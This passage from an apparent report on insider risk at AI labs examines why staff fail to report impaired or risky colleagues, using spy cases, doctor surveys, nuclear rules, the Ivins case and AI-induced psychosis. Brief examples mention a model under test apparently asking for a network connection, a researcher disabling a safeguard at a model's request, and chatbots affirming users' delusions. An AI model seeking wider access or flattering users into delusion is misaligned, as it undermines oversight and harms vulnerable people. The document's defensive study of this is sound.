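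For an AI lab, this suggests that staff will report concerns about a colleague's conduct more readily than concerns about a colleague's judgement. The missing reviews resemble a security breach, while the researcher's exhaustion is the kind of personal matter that staff with security clearances preferred not to report.

However, focus group answers about serious breaches may be too optimistic. Wood and Marshall-Mies also describe Jerry Whitworth, a spy inside the US Navy. His colleagues saw him copying a sensitive communications line without permission, saw classified papers in his personal locker, and knew he took such papers home. They assumed he was trying to keep up with his work, so none of them reported him before his arrest.

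Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst who spied for Israel, was caught because of what a supervisor and a co-worker noticed. The supervisor had caught Pollard lying and knew his work was late, but took these as signs of a bad employee rather than a security risk. The supervisor began to see him as a security risk when the co-worker reported seeing Pollard carry a package of top secret material out of the building on a Friday afternoon.

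Some convicted spies have said that colleagues could have intervened earlier. Jeffrey Carney said in an interview from prison that he wished someone had told his supervisor he was not coping, because it might have stopped him for a while. *Turning a Blind Eye to Spies* (Harper's Magazine, 1994) excerpts a leaked government report based on interviews with convicted spies. Some said nobody had noticed their stress or depression, while others said supervisors or co-workers had seen the signs and dismissed them. Convicted spies have an interest in sharing the blame, and most people under severe stress never betray anyone, so their accounts are weak evidence that a colleague's report would have prevented the crimes.

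Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended that the government narrow its reporting rules so that employees would have to report only behaviour on a short list of clear threats. Supervisors would refer people with personal troubles to counselling or other help. PERSEREC's 2005 follow-up by Wood, Crawford and Lang, *Reporting of Counterintelligence and Security Indicators by Supervisors and Coworkers*, compared the various reporting policies and led to such a list. *Personnel Security*, a web page from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, describes the listed behaviours as serious and requiring "little or no speculation".

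Even with the list, experts whom PERSEREC (2019) interviewed were still asking for clearer policy and for training based on realistic scenarios. Such a list also suits espionage better than failing judgement, which an observer can rarely recognise without some speculation. A lab that adopted only the short list would depend on supervisors to deal with nearly every judgement concern, including those about their own friends.

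### Assuming that someone else will act

Someone who is convinced that a colleague is in trouble may still expect another person to say so. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*. In Darley and Latané's best-known experiment, from 1968, students sat in separate rooms and talked over an intercom. They then heard a recording of what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of the students who believed that only they could hear it, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought one other student was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were.

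A 2011 meta-analysis in *Psychological Bulletin* by Peter Fischer and colleagues confirmed the effect but found it modest. Across 105 results from more than 7,700 participants, the presence of other bystanders reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation on average. The effect was weaker when people saw the situation as dangerous. A colleague's failing judgement seldom looks like an emergency, so people may be especially inclined to wait for each other to act. But teammates, unlike strangers in an experiment, can ask each other whether anyone has spoken to the manager.

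More direct evidence about colleagues comes from American medicine. *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences* (DesRoches, Rao and colleagues, JAMA, 2010) reports a survey of doctors in seven specialties, answered by 1,891 of the 2,938 who were eligible. Only 64% completely agreed that doctors should report every significantly impaired or incompetent colleague, although the American Medical Association's code of ethics requires it and many states legally require doctors to report impairment. About 69% felt at least somewhat prepared to deal with an impaired colleague, and 64% with an incompetent one.

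In the previous three years, 309 of the doctors (17%) had personally known of an impaired or incompetent colleague in their own hospital, group or practice. Two-thirds of them (204) had reported the most recent case to a hospital, clinic, professional society or other authority. All 309 were also asked whether any of seven reasons had stopped them from reporting at some time in those three years.

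| Reason for not reporting | Share of the 309 doctors |
|---|---|
| Thought someone else was taking care of the problem | 19% |
| Believed nothing would happen as a result | 15% |
| Feared retribution | 12% |
| Believed it was not their responsibility | 10% |
| Believed the colleague would be excessively punished | 9% |
| Did not know how to report | 8% |
| Believed it could easily happen to them | 8% |

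DesRoches and colleagues calculated all seven percentages from everyone who knew of such a colleague, including doctors who had reported the latest case. American Medical News (2010), which gives the last two figures, wrongly presents all seven as shares of the doctors who did not report. The top reason applied to 58 doctors. If all 58 were among the 100 or so who had not reported their latest case, more than half of that group had been relying on someone else. It is unclear from the survey whether they all were, because a doctor may have reported one colleague and kept quiet about another.

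Reporting also varied with the doctor's position. In hospitals and medical schools, about three-quarters of those who knew of such a colleague had reported them, compared with 44% in practices of one or two doctors. DesRoches and colleagues suggest that doctors in these small practices may not know the procedures, or may depend on other doctors for referrals. The figure was 45% among graduates of foreign medical schools and 73% among graduates of American ones. Doctors from underrepresented ethnic minorities also reported less often, though only 27 of them knew of such a colleague. Both groups may feel more exposed to retribution because they are outsiders. An AI researcher whose visa depends on their job could well feel the same way.

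The true rate of silence among doctors is probably higher, since people dislike admitting that they failed in a duty. Some of the colleagues may also have been competent, because a doctor can mistake a disagreement about treatment for incompetence. An AI lab should not assume that its staff would do better than the doctors, who had a professional duty to report.

### Loyalty to a colleague, a team or a mission

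Even someone who accepts that speaking up is their job may feel they owe more to the colleague than to the lab. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, argue that reporting brings fairness (treating everyone the same) into conflict with loyalty (favouring one's own people). They tested this in five studies with paid volunteers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks.

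In the first study, 83 people rated how likely they would be to report offences ranging from stealing a dollar out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. Those who put fairness above loyalty were somewhat more willing to report (a correlation of 0.28). Average willingness fell with closeness to the offender, from 5.32 on a seven-point scale for a stranger to 5.02 for an acquaintance, 4.48 for a close friend and 4.27 for a relative.

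In two further studies, with 142 and 151 people, Waytz and colleagues had some participants write about why fairness matters more than loyalty and others about why loyalty matters more than fairness. Those who wrote in favour of fairness were more willing to report, scoring 4.98 against 4.47 in one study and 4.67 against 4.30 in the other. The essays mainly affected willingness to report friends and family, and had little effect on willingness to report a stranger.

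Another 135 people recalled a real occasion when they had or had not reported someone they knew. Those who had reported said fairness influenced them more than loyalty, while those who had stayed silent said the reverse. In the last study, 157 people saw shoddy work that they believed another worker had done. Those who had first written about fairness were more inclined to say the worker had broken the rules and to recommend blocking them, averaging 4.36 against 3.72 on a seven-point scale.

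These experiments show that loyalty can influence reporting, but they are weaker evidence of how much it matters in a workplace. Most of the answers concerned imaginary offences, and the people who recalled real ones may have chosen a flattering explanation. In the last study, the offender was a fictitious stranger, and participants lost nothing by reporting.

*The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) looked for the same pattern among US federal employees. It used a 2010 government survey, which drew responses from 42,020 of the 71,970 people invited. Some 3,770 respondents said that in the past year they had personally observed, or had direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity involving their agency. Of these, 1,764 had told a supervisor or another authority and 1,312 had not reported it at all.

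Dungan and colleagues then tested 14 factors that might separate the two groups. Concern for people outside the organisation was most strongly associated with reporting. Each extra point on a five-point scale was associated with 32% higher odds of reporting. They measured loyalty by asking how much worry about harming the organisation's reputation or relations with co-workers would affect a decision to report. Each extra point on that four-point scale was associated with about 12% lower odds. People who doubted that the matter was serious enough, or that there was enough proof, were also less likely to report.

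The result for loyalty is less secure than the result for concern for others, because it became statistically marginal once the analysis accounted for how frequent and costly the wrongdoing was. The survey also measured attitudes after people had decided whether to report, so some may have cited loyalty to explain their silence. A second study, of American workers recruited online, found a similar pattern under more controlled conditions. However, most of the wrongdoing the federal employees had seen was waste, and reporting a badly run programme is easier than reporting a friend.

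Nobody appears to have measured loyalty in AI teams, but there are reasons to expect it to be strong. In a team of six, someone who reports a colleague may sit beside them the next morning, and the project may stall if that colleague is sent home. The wider industry is also small. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, describe it as relatively tight-knit and expect that reporting could have serious social consequences. A person who falls out with a teammate may meet the same people at parties and at their next employer.

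Colleagues also hold back out of admiration. A star researcher has often been right when everyone else objected, so contempt for objections can look like the confidence that led to the last breakthrough. The psychologist Edwin Hollander used the term *idiosyncrasy credit* for the extra freedom that groups allow members who have proved their worth. Junior colleagues may also need the star to co-author a paper or write a reference.

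A shared mission can discourage or encourage reporting. People who believe that their lab must develop powerful AI before a careless rival does may think that losing their best researcher for a month is more dangerous than letting that researcher keep working while exhausted. But the same belief could persuade someone to report if they think first of the people a badly tested model might hurt. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often have to choose between different loyalties, not just between loyalty and fairness. They suggest that organisations can make reporting easier by drawing attention to the larger groups employees belong to.

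### Finding a route

People who are ready to speak may not know whom to tell. Among the federal employees who had seen wrongdoing, 601 (16%) told only friends, relatives, co-workers or someone the survey did not identify. Dungan and colleagues left these employees out of the main analysis because the people they told might have had no power to act. Employees who better understood what the government's oversight bodies do were more likely to have reported to an authority.

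There is some sign of the same problem at AI labs. In 2025 AIWI published a few anonymous remarks by insiders at leading AI companies. One said they were not well informed about their employer's whistleblowing procedures and felt uncomfortable asking about them. Another expected that using an official channel would bring subtle, indirect consequences rather than dismissal. AIWI chose these remarks for a campaign to make companies publish their policies, and a handful of quotations can't show how common such views are. Still, the first remark points to a practical difficulty, since asking how to report someone can attract attention.

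Better evidence may come from a survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University. Staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can anonymously answer questions about the concerns they might raise, the barriers to speaking up and the channels available. The survey was still open in June 2026, and AIWI had promised to publish a report. Participation is voluntary, and people with a bad experience may be more likely to respond or more afraid to, so the results will not show what share of all lab staff holds a given view.

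### Weighing the cost of acting

At the last step, a person knows what they have seen and where to report it, and must decide whether reporting is worthwhile. The doctors in the JAMA survey cited the belief that nothing would happen slightly more often than fear of retaliation, the familiar reason for staying silent. Some worried instead that the colleague would be punished excessively, and the defence employees had similar fears.

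Beri and Baker looked for such deterrents in 30 whistleblower cases that began between 1978 and 2020. They drew the cases at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers and relied on press reports, interviews and academic work. They often could not tell from these sources whether a particular deterrent had been present.

| Deterrent | Present | Absent | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of social standing | 14 | 7 | 9 |
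| Retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 |
| Doubt that anyone would act on the report | 12 | 5 | 13 |
| Legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 |
| Expected effect on the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 |

Everyone in the sample reported, and most became well known for it, so the counts show what these people overcame, which may not be what stops others. For example, in the last row, only two of the 30 seem to have been held back by what their report might do to the organisation, whereas the federal survey linked that kind of worry to silence. People who felt this worry most strongly may never have reported, and so would not appear on any list of whistleblowers. The cases also mostly concern wrongdoing by organisations, such as fraud and safety violations, rather than a colleague's fitness to work.

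The federal survey also suggests that fear of retaliation is only part of the explanation. People who feared reprisal more said they would be less likely to report in a hypothetical case, but this fear did not predict whether those who had seen wrongdoing had actually reported it. However, people who attached great importance to confidentiality and protection were less likely to have reported. Protection therefore matters, but it will not by itself persuade people who think that reporting is pointless or cruel.

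### Matching remedies to barriers

| Step | What stops people | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Slow change, or an interest in not seeing it | Regular occasions to compare present habits with past ones, with someone from outside the team |
| Interpreting | Innocent explanations, calm colleagues and vague rules | Concrete examples, and someone with whom to talk through a doubt |
| Feeling responsible | The belief that someone else has spoken | A clear message to report even if others may have done so |
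| Feeling responsible | Loyalty to a friend, a star or the mission | Help for the subject where possible, and reminders of who else could be hurt |
| Choosing a route | Not knowing the procedure | Instructions that reach all staff without their having to ask |
| Acting | The belief that nothing will happen | Feedback to the reporter |
| Acting | Fear for oneself | Confidentiality and protection from retaliation |
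| Acting | Fear for the colleague | A proportionate response that does not begin with punishment |

Most of these remedies are inferred from the reasons people gave for staying silent, and the studies did not test them in a workplace. Some also have drawbacks. If a lab tells everyone to report a concern even if others may have already reported it, it will receive more duplicate and mistaken reports. Feedback may reassure the reporter, but it can also reveal private information about the person reported. A lab can describe reporting as a way to help a colleague only if that is usually true. If the first researcher reported for exhaustion loses their job, teammates are unlikely to report the next one.

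## Deciding what should be reported

Government employees with security clearances hesitated to report colleagues partly because nobody had told them which behaviour counted as serious. A lab can remove some of that doubt by publishing a short standard. The basic rule is that reports should describe what the person did or said and how it affected the work, without diagnosing them, judging their personality or mentioning their opinions.

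### How to word a report

These invented examples apply the rule to an AI lab.

| Poor wording | Usable wording | Fault in the poor version |
|---|---|---|
| "He's depressed." | "He has missed four of the last five evaluation reviews, and twice he signed off results before the run had finished." | Diagnosis |
| "She's arrogant." | "On 3 and 10 March, two of us told her that test questions had leaked into the training data. She ended the discussion both times, and the scores went into the release summary uncorrected." | Personality |
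| "He's a doomer and can't be trusted." | "He told me he would delete the checkpoint before the release, and on Tuesday he asked me for the storage password." | Opinion |
| "She thinks the model is alive." | "She gave the model under test a network connection because, she said, it had asked for one. The test plan forbids that." | Opinion |
| "He's up to something." | "On Friday at 11 p.m. I saw him copying a folder of weights to an external drive. I don't know whether he had permission." | Suspicion with no facts |

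The recipient can check a usable report against evidence such as an attendance record or a storage log. The person reported can also respond to it. For example, a researcher reported for using an external drive may have written permission, but one reported for being arrogant cannot produce evidence to disprove it.

Real testimony often mixes labels with claims that others can check. In July 2008 a psychotherapist, Jean Carol Duley, warned a Maryland court about her patient Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist whom the FBI suspected of posting anthrax spores. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Therapist says Ivins was planning to kill*, she called him a "sociopathic, homicidal killer". She also said that he had bought a gun and a bulletproof vest, and had boasted of roaming the streets hoping to stab someone. The police could have looked for the gun that afternoon, whereas the accuracy of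 the label depended on her ability to diagnose him.

A good report also gives dates, separates what the reporter saw from what others told them, and mentions any innocent explanation they know of. Often the most useful detail is whether the behaviour is new for that person, since someone may have always sent blunt messages at midnight. Without that detail, a reporting rule can hurt people who have always been unusual, including autistic colleagues whose directness others misread.

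The rule has drawbacks. Failing judgement may appear as a pattern, without any one incident that could be dated, and a strict reporting form might deter the teammate who has noticed it. That person can still describe a run of decisions: "In four of the last six design reviews he chose the option with no testing, and he couldn't explain why." A malicious reporter can also learn to write this way. Someone who logs every late form a rival submits will produce a report that sounds factual and may be accurate in every line, so the recipient still has to ask whether other people on the team submit forms late.

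### Three levels of urgency

A lab could sort concerns by what the reporter should do next. The levels below are a proposal for AI work, and nobody appears to have tested them.

| Level | What a colleague might see | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talk | Weeks of exhaustion or withdrawal from the team, with no sign that the work has suffered | Speak to the person, or ask a confidential adviser how to |
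| Report soon | Repeatedly skipped reviews, experiments hidden from the team, or a marked change in judgement | Report within a day or two |
| Report at once | Threats of violence or suicide, an attempt to remove weights, or a safeguard disabled without authorisation | Contact security or the emergency services, then report |

At the lowest level of concern, such as exhaustion, nobody opens a file. Exhaustion is common in the weeks before a release, and a lab that collected reports of it would soon hold records on most of its staff. A friend who says "you look terrible, can someone else take the Thursday run?" may solve the problem quickly. If the tired person is the reporter's boss, it is safer to talk to an adviser first.

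The person's access can change the level of a concern. Sleeping only four hours matters more if the person will approve a large training run that night than if they are drafting a paper. A concern should also move to a higher level if the behaviour continues after someone has talked to the person about it, or if the person begins to hide it. At the highest level, the reporter should not confront the colleague before reporting, since someone who is removing model weights could finish removing them or destroy the evidence.

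Engineers sometimes disable safeguards for good reasons, for instance to find out what a model can do without them. A colleague who sees this may not know whether anyone authorised it. They can say so in the report and let security check, which takes a few minutes if the paperwork exists.

In the hypothetical case from the start, the 4 a.m. messages alone would call for a conversation. The two missing reviews should be reported promptly. The third teammate, whose objections the researcher keeps dismissing, should also report soon, provided they can name some of the decisions and say what happened to the work afterwards.

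### Standards in nuclear work and aviation

American nuclear plants have used a behaviour-based standard for years. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Fitness for Duty Programs* (2008) requires plant operators to arrange *behavioural observation*, in which trained people watch for signs of drug or alcohol use and for impairment "from fatigue or any cause" that could endanger the public. Workers covered by the rule must report their concerns about each other to designated staff. Because "any cause" is included, they can report an exhausted colleague who has broken no rule, which addresses the gap in the AI laws.

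Before they get access, workers must be trained to detect worsening performance, signs of impairment and changes in behaviour. They must score at least 80% in an examination, and about once a year they must either take a refresher or pass the examination again. Operators must also provide a confidential assistance programme for people with problems that could affect their work. Operators cannot require the programme's counsellors to routinely pass on the names of people who come forward themselves, but counsellors must alert managers to anyone who poses an immediate hazard. Under the section published by FindLaw, a worker who shows signs of impairment that do not suggest substance abuse or fatigue can return only after the problem is resolved and an assessment finds them fit.

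The Department of Energy sets a stricter standard for people who work with nuclear explosive devices and certain nuclear materials. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Human Reliability Program* (2004) requires them to meet the highest standards of reliability and physical and mental suitability. The department continuously evaluates them to find anyone whose judgement may be impaired by illness, drugs, alcohol or "any other condition or circumstance", according to a notice reproduced in vLex's *Human Reliability Program*. A supervisor who reasonably believes that someone is unreliable, based on listed behaviours and conditions, must immediately remove them from these duties, according to the text on FindLaw. The regulation treats this removal as a precaution, and the person can later ask for a hearing.

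Some of the listed signs are specific, such as threats to destroy property or violations of safety procedures. Others are much vaguer, such as moodiness, the appearance of unusual stress, and hostility towards authority. An AI lab should not copy the vaguer ones, because "hostility towards authority" could describe any researcher who argues with executives about a release date, and most people look stressed the week before a release.

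Two expert panels considered insider threats in research on dangerous pathogens, judged the existing procedures sufficient, and rejected the wide use of nuclear-style measures such as random drug tests, observation of off-duty behaviour, annual psychological assessments and compulsory waivers of medical privacy (Culp, 2013). Culp disputes their conclusion. For an AI lab, the useful part of the nuclear model is probably the cheapest one, which is teaching everyone with sensitive access what to look for and whom to tell. Nuclear control rooms also have written procedures that make lapses easy to see, but research often has no agreed normal way to do the job, so lab training would need examples from the lab's own work.

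Colleagues may see no sign that someone poses a serious risk, as a case from aviation shows. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, reported in 2016 that he had probably been suffering from a psychotic depressive episode. He had seen several doctors in the preceding months, and one had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. None of them told the aviation authorities. When the BEA interviewed the pilots and instructors who had recently flown with him, they described nothing in his behaviour that had worried them.

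At the time of the 2015 Germanwings crash, European rules relied on pilots to stop flying and seek advice when they knew their health had declined. The BEA, the French air accident investigator, thought the co-pilot had probably kept quiet for fear of losing his career, and that a lack of insurance against lost income may have added to that fear. It also criticised the lack of clear guidance in Germany on when a danger to the public outweighs medical confidentiality. Since 2021, European airlines have had to arrange a psychological assessment before a pilot starts flying for them, and to offer a non-punitive support programme. A standard for what colleagues should report would not have helped in this case, because they had little to observe. A lab therefore also needs a way for researchers to say that they are unwell without losing their place on the project.

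### Unusual views about AI

Some beliefs that would alarm people in most offices are ordinary in the AI industry. In May 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Other senior researchers think such fears are absurd. A few take seriously the possibility that a model has experiences, and Anthropic began a research programme on that question in 2025. Someone who holds any of these views is only taking a position in an ongoing debate.

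Psychiatry makes a similar allowance. The DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, excludes from its definition of a delusion any belief that other members of a person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept. Soviet psychiatrists made no such allowance when they diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia" and counted a fixed desire to reform society among its symptoms.

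A lab should apply the same standard of conduct to researchers whatever they believe about AI risk. A researcher who is certain that AI will kill everyone but follows every review procedure has done nothing reportable. If a colleague who finds the risk laughable switches off the monitoring on a test because they think it is a waste of time, that is reportable. A sudden change from one view to the other is harder to interpret because it can result from strain or from reading a good paper, so anyone considering a report should ask what else has changed.

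### Beliefs that a chatbot has reinforced

Since 2025 clinicians have described patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots. The press calls this "AI psychosis". It deserves particular care at an AI lab, because talking to a model all day is part of the job there. A colleague might therefore miss a real problem or mistake enthusiasm for one.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who came to believe that she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. She worked in medicine and had experience with large language models, but knowing how they work did not protect her. She had also gone without sleep and was taking prescription stimulants. The chatbot encouraged her and told her she wasn't crazy. She recovered after hospital treatment but relapsed three months later,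 after stopping her antipsychotic medication, resuming the stimulants and continuing to use chatbots heavily. Because there were so many possible causes, nobody can say how much the chatbot contributed.

Researchers at Stanford University read the chat transcripts of 19 people whose conversations had gone badly. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) summarises the pattern they found. A user offers a grandiose or paranoid idea, and the chatbot affirms it and helps to develop it, without the resistance a friend would give. Some users thought they had discovered a uniquely conscious chatbot. Relationships and careers were ruined, and one person died by suicide. The transcripts show how such a spiral develops, but they can't show how often one happens, because the sample was small and drawn from cases that went wrong.

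Available estimates suggest that AI psychosis is rare. Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, a post by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, used a survey of his readers to estimate a yearly incidence of between 1 in 10,000 people under a loose definition and 1 in 100,000 under a strict one. At the higher rate, a lab with 2,000 researchers would average one case every five years. The rate at labs could be higher, because their staff use chatbots far more than most people do. Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* reports that a RAND study of the security implications found 49 documented cases.

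*Manipulating minds*, a RAND report by Treyger, Matveyenko and Ayer, considers whether language models, and eventually more capable systems, could threaten national security by inducing psychosis, including whether somebody could use a model to do this deliberately and at scale. According to HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security*, the main findings are that the evidence is too limited to establish scale or cause, and that near-term effects are likely to be limited and unlikely to reach key national security roles. RAND is more concerned about targeted manipulation, and about future systems that might influence high-risk individuals. A researcher who can copy a model's weights would be an obvious target for either, though this is an inference from the finding and there is no known case.

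Most of the reported cases involved people with earlier mental health conditions, but this doesn't justify a lab asking about psychiatric history, since the great majority of people with such a history never develop these beliefs. Feehly reports in *Truth, Romance and the Divine* that researchers disagree about whether chatbots cause new delusions or give an existing vulnerability an outlet, but a colleague doesn't need to settle this question before reporting a concern.

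Pierre and colleagues suggest two warning signs: immersion, when somebody uses a chatbot for so long that sleep and human company suffer, and deification, when they treat it as a superhuman authority. Both are hard to apply in a lab, where twelve hours with a model may be a normal day and some researchers have good reason to trust a model more than a colleague on a mathematical question. The American Psychiatric Association's *AI-Induced Psychosis with Dr. Adrian Preda*, a podcast episode with synthetic hosts, groups the red flags under thought, mood, behaviour and sleep. Colleagues can observe behaviour and sleep far more reliably than thought and mood.

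Colleagues can decide what to report by considering whether the researcher still checks the model's claims against anything outside the conversation. Suppose someone announces that their new training method is a breakthrough, citing a chatbot's answers as confirmation. If they submit the method for the usual tests, they may just be excited. If they cancel the tests because they trust the chatbot's assurance that the method works, a teammate should report that soon and quote the researcher's stated reason. If they start to disable a safeguard at a model's request, a teammate should report it immediately.

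### The Bruce Ivins case

The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people and sickened 17, are the best-documented example of scattered warning signs about a scientist with dangerous access. The FBI concluded that Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease laboratory in Maryland since 1980, had posted them alone. He killed himself in 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him. A federal judge then authorised a nine-member panel to review his psychiatric and investigative records, and the panel published a 285-page report in 2011. *Insider Threat Behaviors in the Anthrax Mailings of 2001* (Saathoff, 2023) is an account by the panel's chairman, a forensic psychiatrist. *WMD and Insider Threats* (Gustavson) summarises a talk by another member, Ronald Schouten.

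| Who | What they knew | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Therapists | He talked of killing people, and one therapist stopped treating him in 2000 because of it | Letters from therapists went unread because of their "length and illegibility" |
| Officials who handled his clearance | He had put question marks beside questions about his mental health, and had consented to a review of his records | Nobody followed up the answers or read the records |
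| Nancy Haigwood, a microbiologist who had known him since the 1970s | He had stalked her and vandalised her property, and in September 2001 he emailed her about a coming biological attack | She answered an FBI appeal in 2002, but the investigation turned to him only about four years later |
| Colleagues | He was eccentric and well liked, and wrote funny poems when people retired | One told an investigator that there was "no way" he had done it |
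| His own doctor | He was taking sedatives | The doctor wrote that he was fit to return to the laboratory, in terms that Ivins had largely dictated |

Nobody was responsible for combining what different people knew about Ivins, and several of those people had a duty not to share what they knew. Saathoff adds that Ivins showed his anger to some people and hid it completely from others. Saathoff thinks Ivins's colleagues couldn't imagine he was guilty because they had known him for decades. The Defense Department gave Ivins its highest civilian award in 2003.

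However, the employer received some of the warnings. The panel concluded that information about his disqualifying behaviour was "accessible to personnel had it been pursued", as quoted by Good Morning America. The laboratory left letters unread, so more reports would have achieved little.

By 2008 he was behaving in ways that any reporting standard should cover, and that a colleague could have described without calling him a sociopath. According to Saathoff, he sometimes arrived at work intoxicated, and after an anthrax spill he went home and washed his clothes without reporting it. He also made threats in front of another researcher.

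The investigation also shows that reports of oddness can implicate an innocent person. Before it turned to Ivins, the FBI pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, while a newspaper columnist and members of Congress pressed for action against him. Saathoff says they had pointed to unusual things about Hatfill. Hatfill was innocent, and the government cleared him in 2008 and paid him almost $6 million.

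Ivins's guilt remains in dispute because no court ever tested the evidence. The FBI asked the National Research Council to review its scientific methods. The review's chair, Alice Gast, said the evidence was "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated", according to Arab News. PBS reports that security at the laboratory was poor and that investigators had to eliminate as many as 419 people as suspects. The laboratory's personnel database omitted 213 employees and still listed 80 who had left.

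The panel has critics. Bend Bulletin's *Psychiatrists agree* (2011) notes the chairman's ties to the FBI and quotes people close to Ivins who believe him innocent. Saathoff says the judge did not ask the panel to decide guilt, but the panel still wrote that Ivins was "psychologically disposed to undertake the mailings". A commentary in The Hospitalist objects to psychiatrists using a profile to support a finding of guilt and warns that this dual role invites bias. The panel did not believe in a general profile of a bioterrorist, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012).

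Even if Ivins was innocent, a laboratory should want to know that someone who handles anthrax has threatened people and hidden a spill. The larger weakness in the panel's lesson is hindsight, because the panel started with a man it believed to be a murderer and worked back through his records. It did not count how many other scientists took sedatives, held grudges and had odd hobbies but never hurt anyone.

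### What one report is worth

A hypothetical lab shows why that count matters. It has 2,000 researchers, 20 of them seriously impaired, and two colleagues observe each researcher. Each observer reports 50% of the impaired people they watch and, by mistake, 1% of the unimpaired. For now, assume the two observers decide independently.

The lab could act when either observer reports. The chance that both miss an impaired researcher is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the lab finds 75% of the 20, or 15. The chance that at least one wrongly reports an unimpaired researcher is 1 − 0.99², or 1.99%, which is about 39 of the 1,980. If the lab waits for both observers to report, it finds 0.5² × 20 = 5 impaired researchers and wrongly flags 0.01² × 1,980, or about 0.2, unimpaired researchers.

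Real observers are not independent, because they talk to each other, hear the same rumours and may both dislike the same person. Suppose that when one observer wrongly reports someone, the other also does so 40% of the time instead of 1%, and that when one reports a researcher who is impaired, the other agrees 70% of the time instead of 50%.

| Observers | Lab acts when | Impaired people flagged | Unimpaired people flagged | Share of flagged who are impaired |
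|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Either reports | 15 | 39 | 28% |
| Independent | Both report | 5 | 0.2 | 96% |
| Linked | Either reports | 13 | 32 | 29% |
| Linked | Both report | 7 | 8 | 47% |

Two reports of the same concern are close to proof if the observers are independent, but about as informative as a coin toss if they are not. The recipient should therefore ask how each reporter came to have the concern. Two people who saw different things on different days give the lab much stronger evidence than two people who discussed the same meeting afterwards.

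If exactly one observer reports, the chance that the researcher is seriously impaired is about 20% in both versions, which is 20 times the rate in the lab as a whole. That is enough to justify a short, private check but not a suspension or demotion.

If the lab waited for a second report before acting, and observers were independent, it would miss 15 of its 20 impaired researchers, some of whom can copy model weights. A lab might accept that delay for a mild concern, perhaps through an information escrow, but not for anything urgent. All these figures are invented, and the results depend most on the error rate. If each observer wrongly reported 5% of unimpaired colleagues, acting on a report from either of two observers would flag about 193 of them.

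### Should reporting be compulsory?

The main advantage of a duty to report, like the one in nuclear plants, is that it makes reporting a friend on the team easier, because the person who reports can explain that they had to. The duty also applies to each observer separately, so someone who assumes that a colleague has already reported the behaviour must still report it.

However, a duty to report does not reliably produce reports. Many of the American doctors and cleared government staff described earlier had such a duty and still kept quiet. Punishing silence would also push cautious people to report everything. The error rate at the lab in the example would then rise from 1% towards 5%, and the reports that matter would wait in a much longer queue.

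A duty to report can also stop people from seeking help. Since 2010, Australia has required health practitioners to report colleagues whose impairment puts the public at risk. Western Australia exempted practitioners treating the person, because of concern that sick doctors would avoid care, and a 2020 reform elsewhere in the country raised the threshold for reports by treating practitioners. In a lab, an exhausted researcher might similarly stop confiding in a teammate who would have to report what they said.

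The best compromise is probably a narrow duty to report. Every employee would have to report events at the highest level, such as a threat or an attempt to remove weights, because these are specific and observers can recognise them without much speculation. Managers would also have to pass on any report of skipped reviews or a marked change in judgement, so that they could not suppress it to protect a friend. Other colleagues could choose whether to report these, and nobody would have to report tiredness. The lab would discipline someone for not reporting an event only if it could show that they saw it and understood what it was. Counsellors and advisers would keep what they hear confidential unless they learned of an immediate danger, as they do in the nuclear plants.

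## Choosing the routes for a report

Staff who know what to report still have to decide whom to tell, and the three teammates in the invented case would probably each choose someone different. The one who sees the 4 a.m. messages might want only advice. The one who found the missing reviews has something a compliance officer could check. The third will not go to the manager if the manager is the researcher's biggest admirer.

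Mary Rowe, Linda Wilcox and Howard Gadlin, who all worked as ombuds, looked at why people hesitate when they see behaviour they consider unacceptable. In *Dealing with—or Reporting—‘Unacceptable’ Behavior* (2009), they list some of the most common reasons, including fear of losing relationships and privacy, fear of unspecified "bad consequences", and a lack of evidence. They say people need to see a complaint system as safe, accessible and credible. In a one-page handout, *When People see Unacceptable Behavior* (2009), Rowe adds that many people, including supervisors, hate investigations, and that the person who complains should have a choice of options.

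Someone who is afraid of losing a friend will avoid a route that can only lead to an investigation, but may use one that lets them decide the next step. This is a reason to offer several routes and give reporters some control over what follows. The evidence comes from practitioners' experience, and nobody appears to have compared labs that offer one route with labs that offer several. The reporter's control also needs a limit, because they can't be allowed to block action while a colleague is copying model weights.

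### What each route does

| Route | Who learns what | What it triggers | Whom it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line manager | The manager learns both names | A conversation or a change of duties, often the same day | A teammate worried about exhaustion | The manager is the subject, or depends on the subject's results |
| HR or compliance | A small team learns both names, and witnesses may guess them | A formal inquiry | Someone who saw a broken rule | The team finds no violation and closes the case |
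| Third-party hotline | An outside operator takes the report and passes it on, with or without the reporter's name | A case for compliance | Someone who wants distance or anonymity | The report returns to the people the reporter distrusts |
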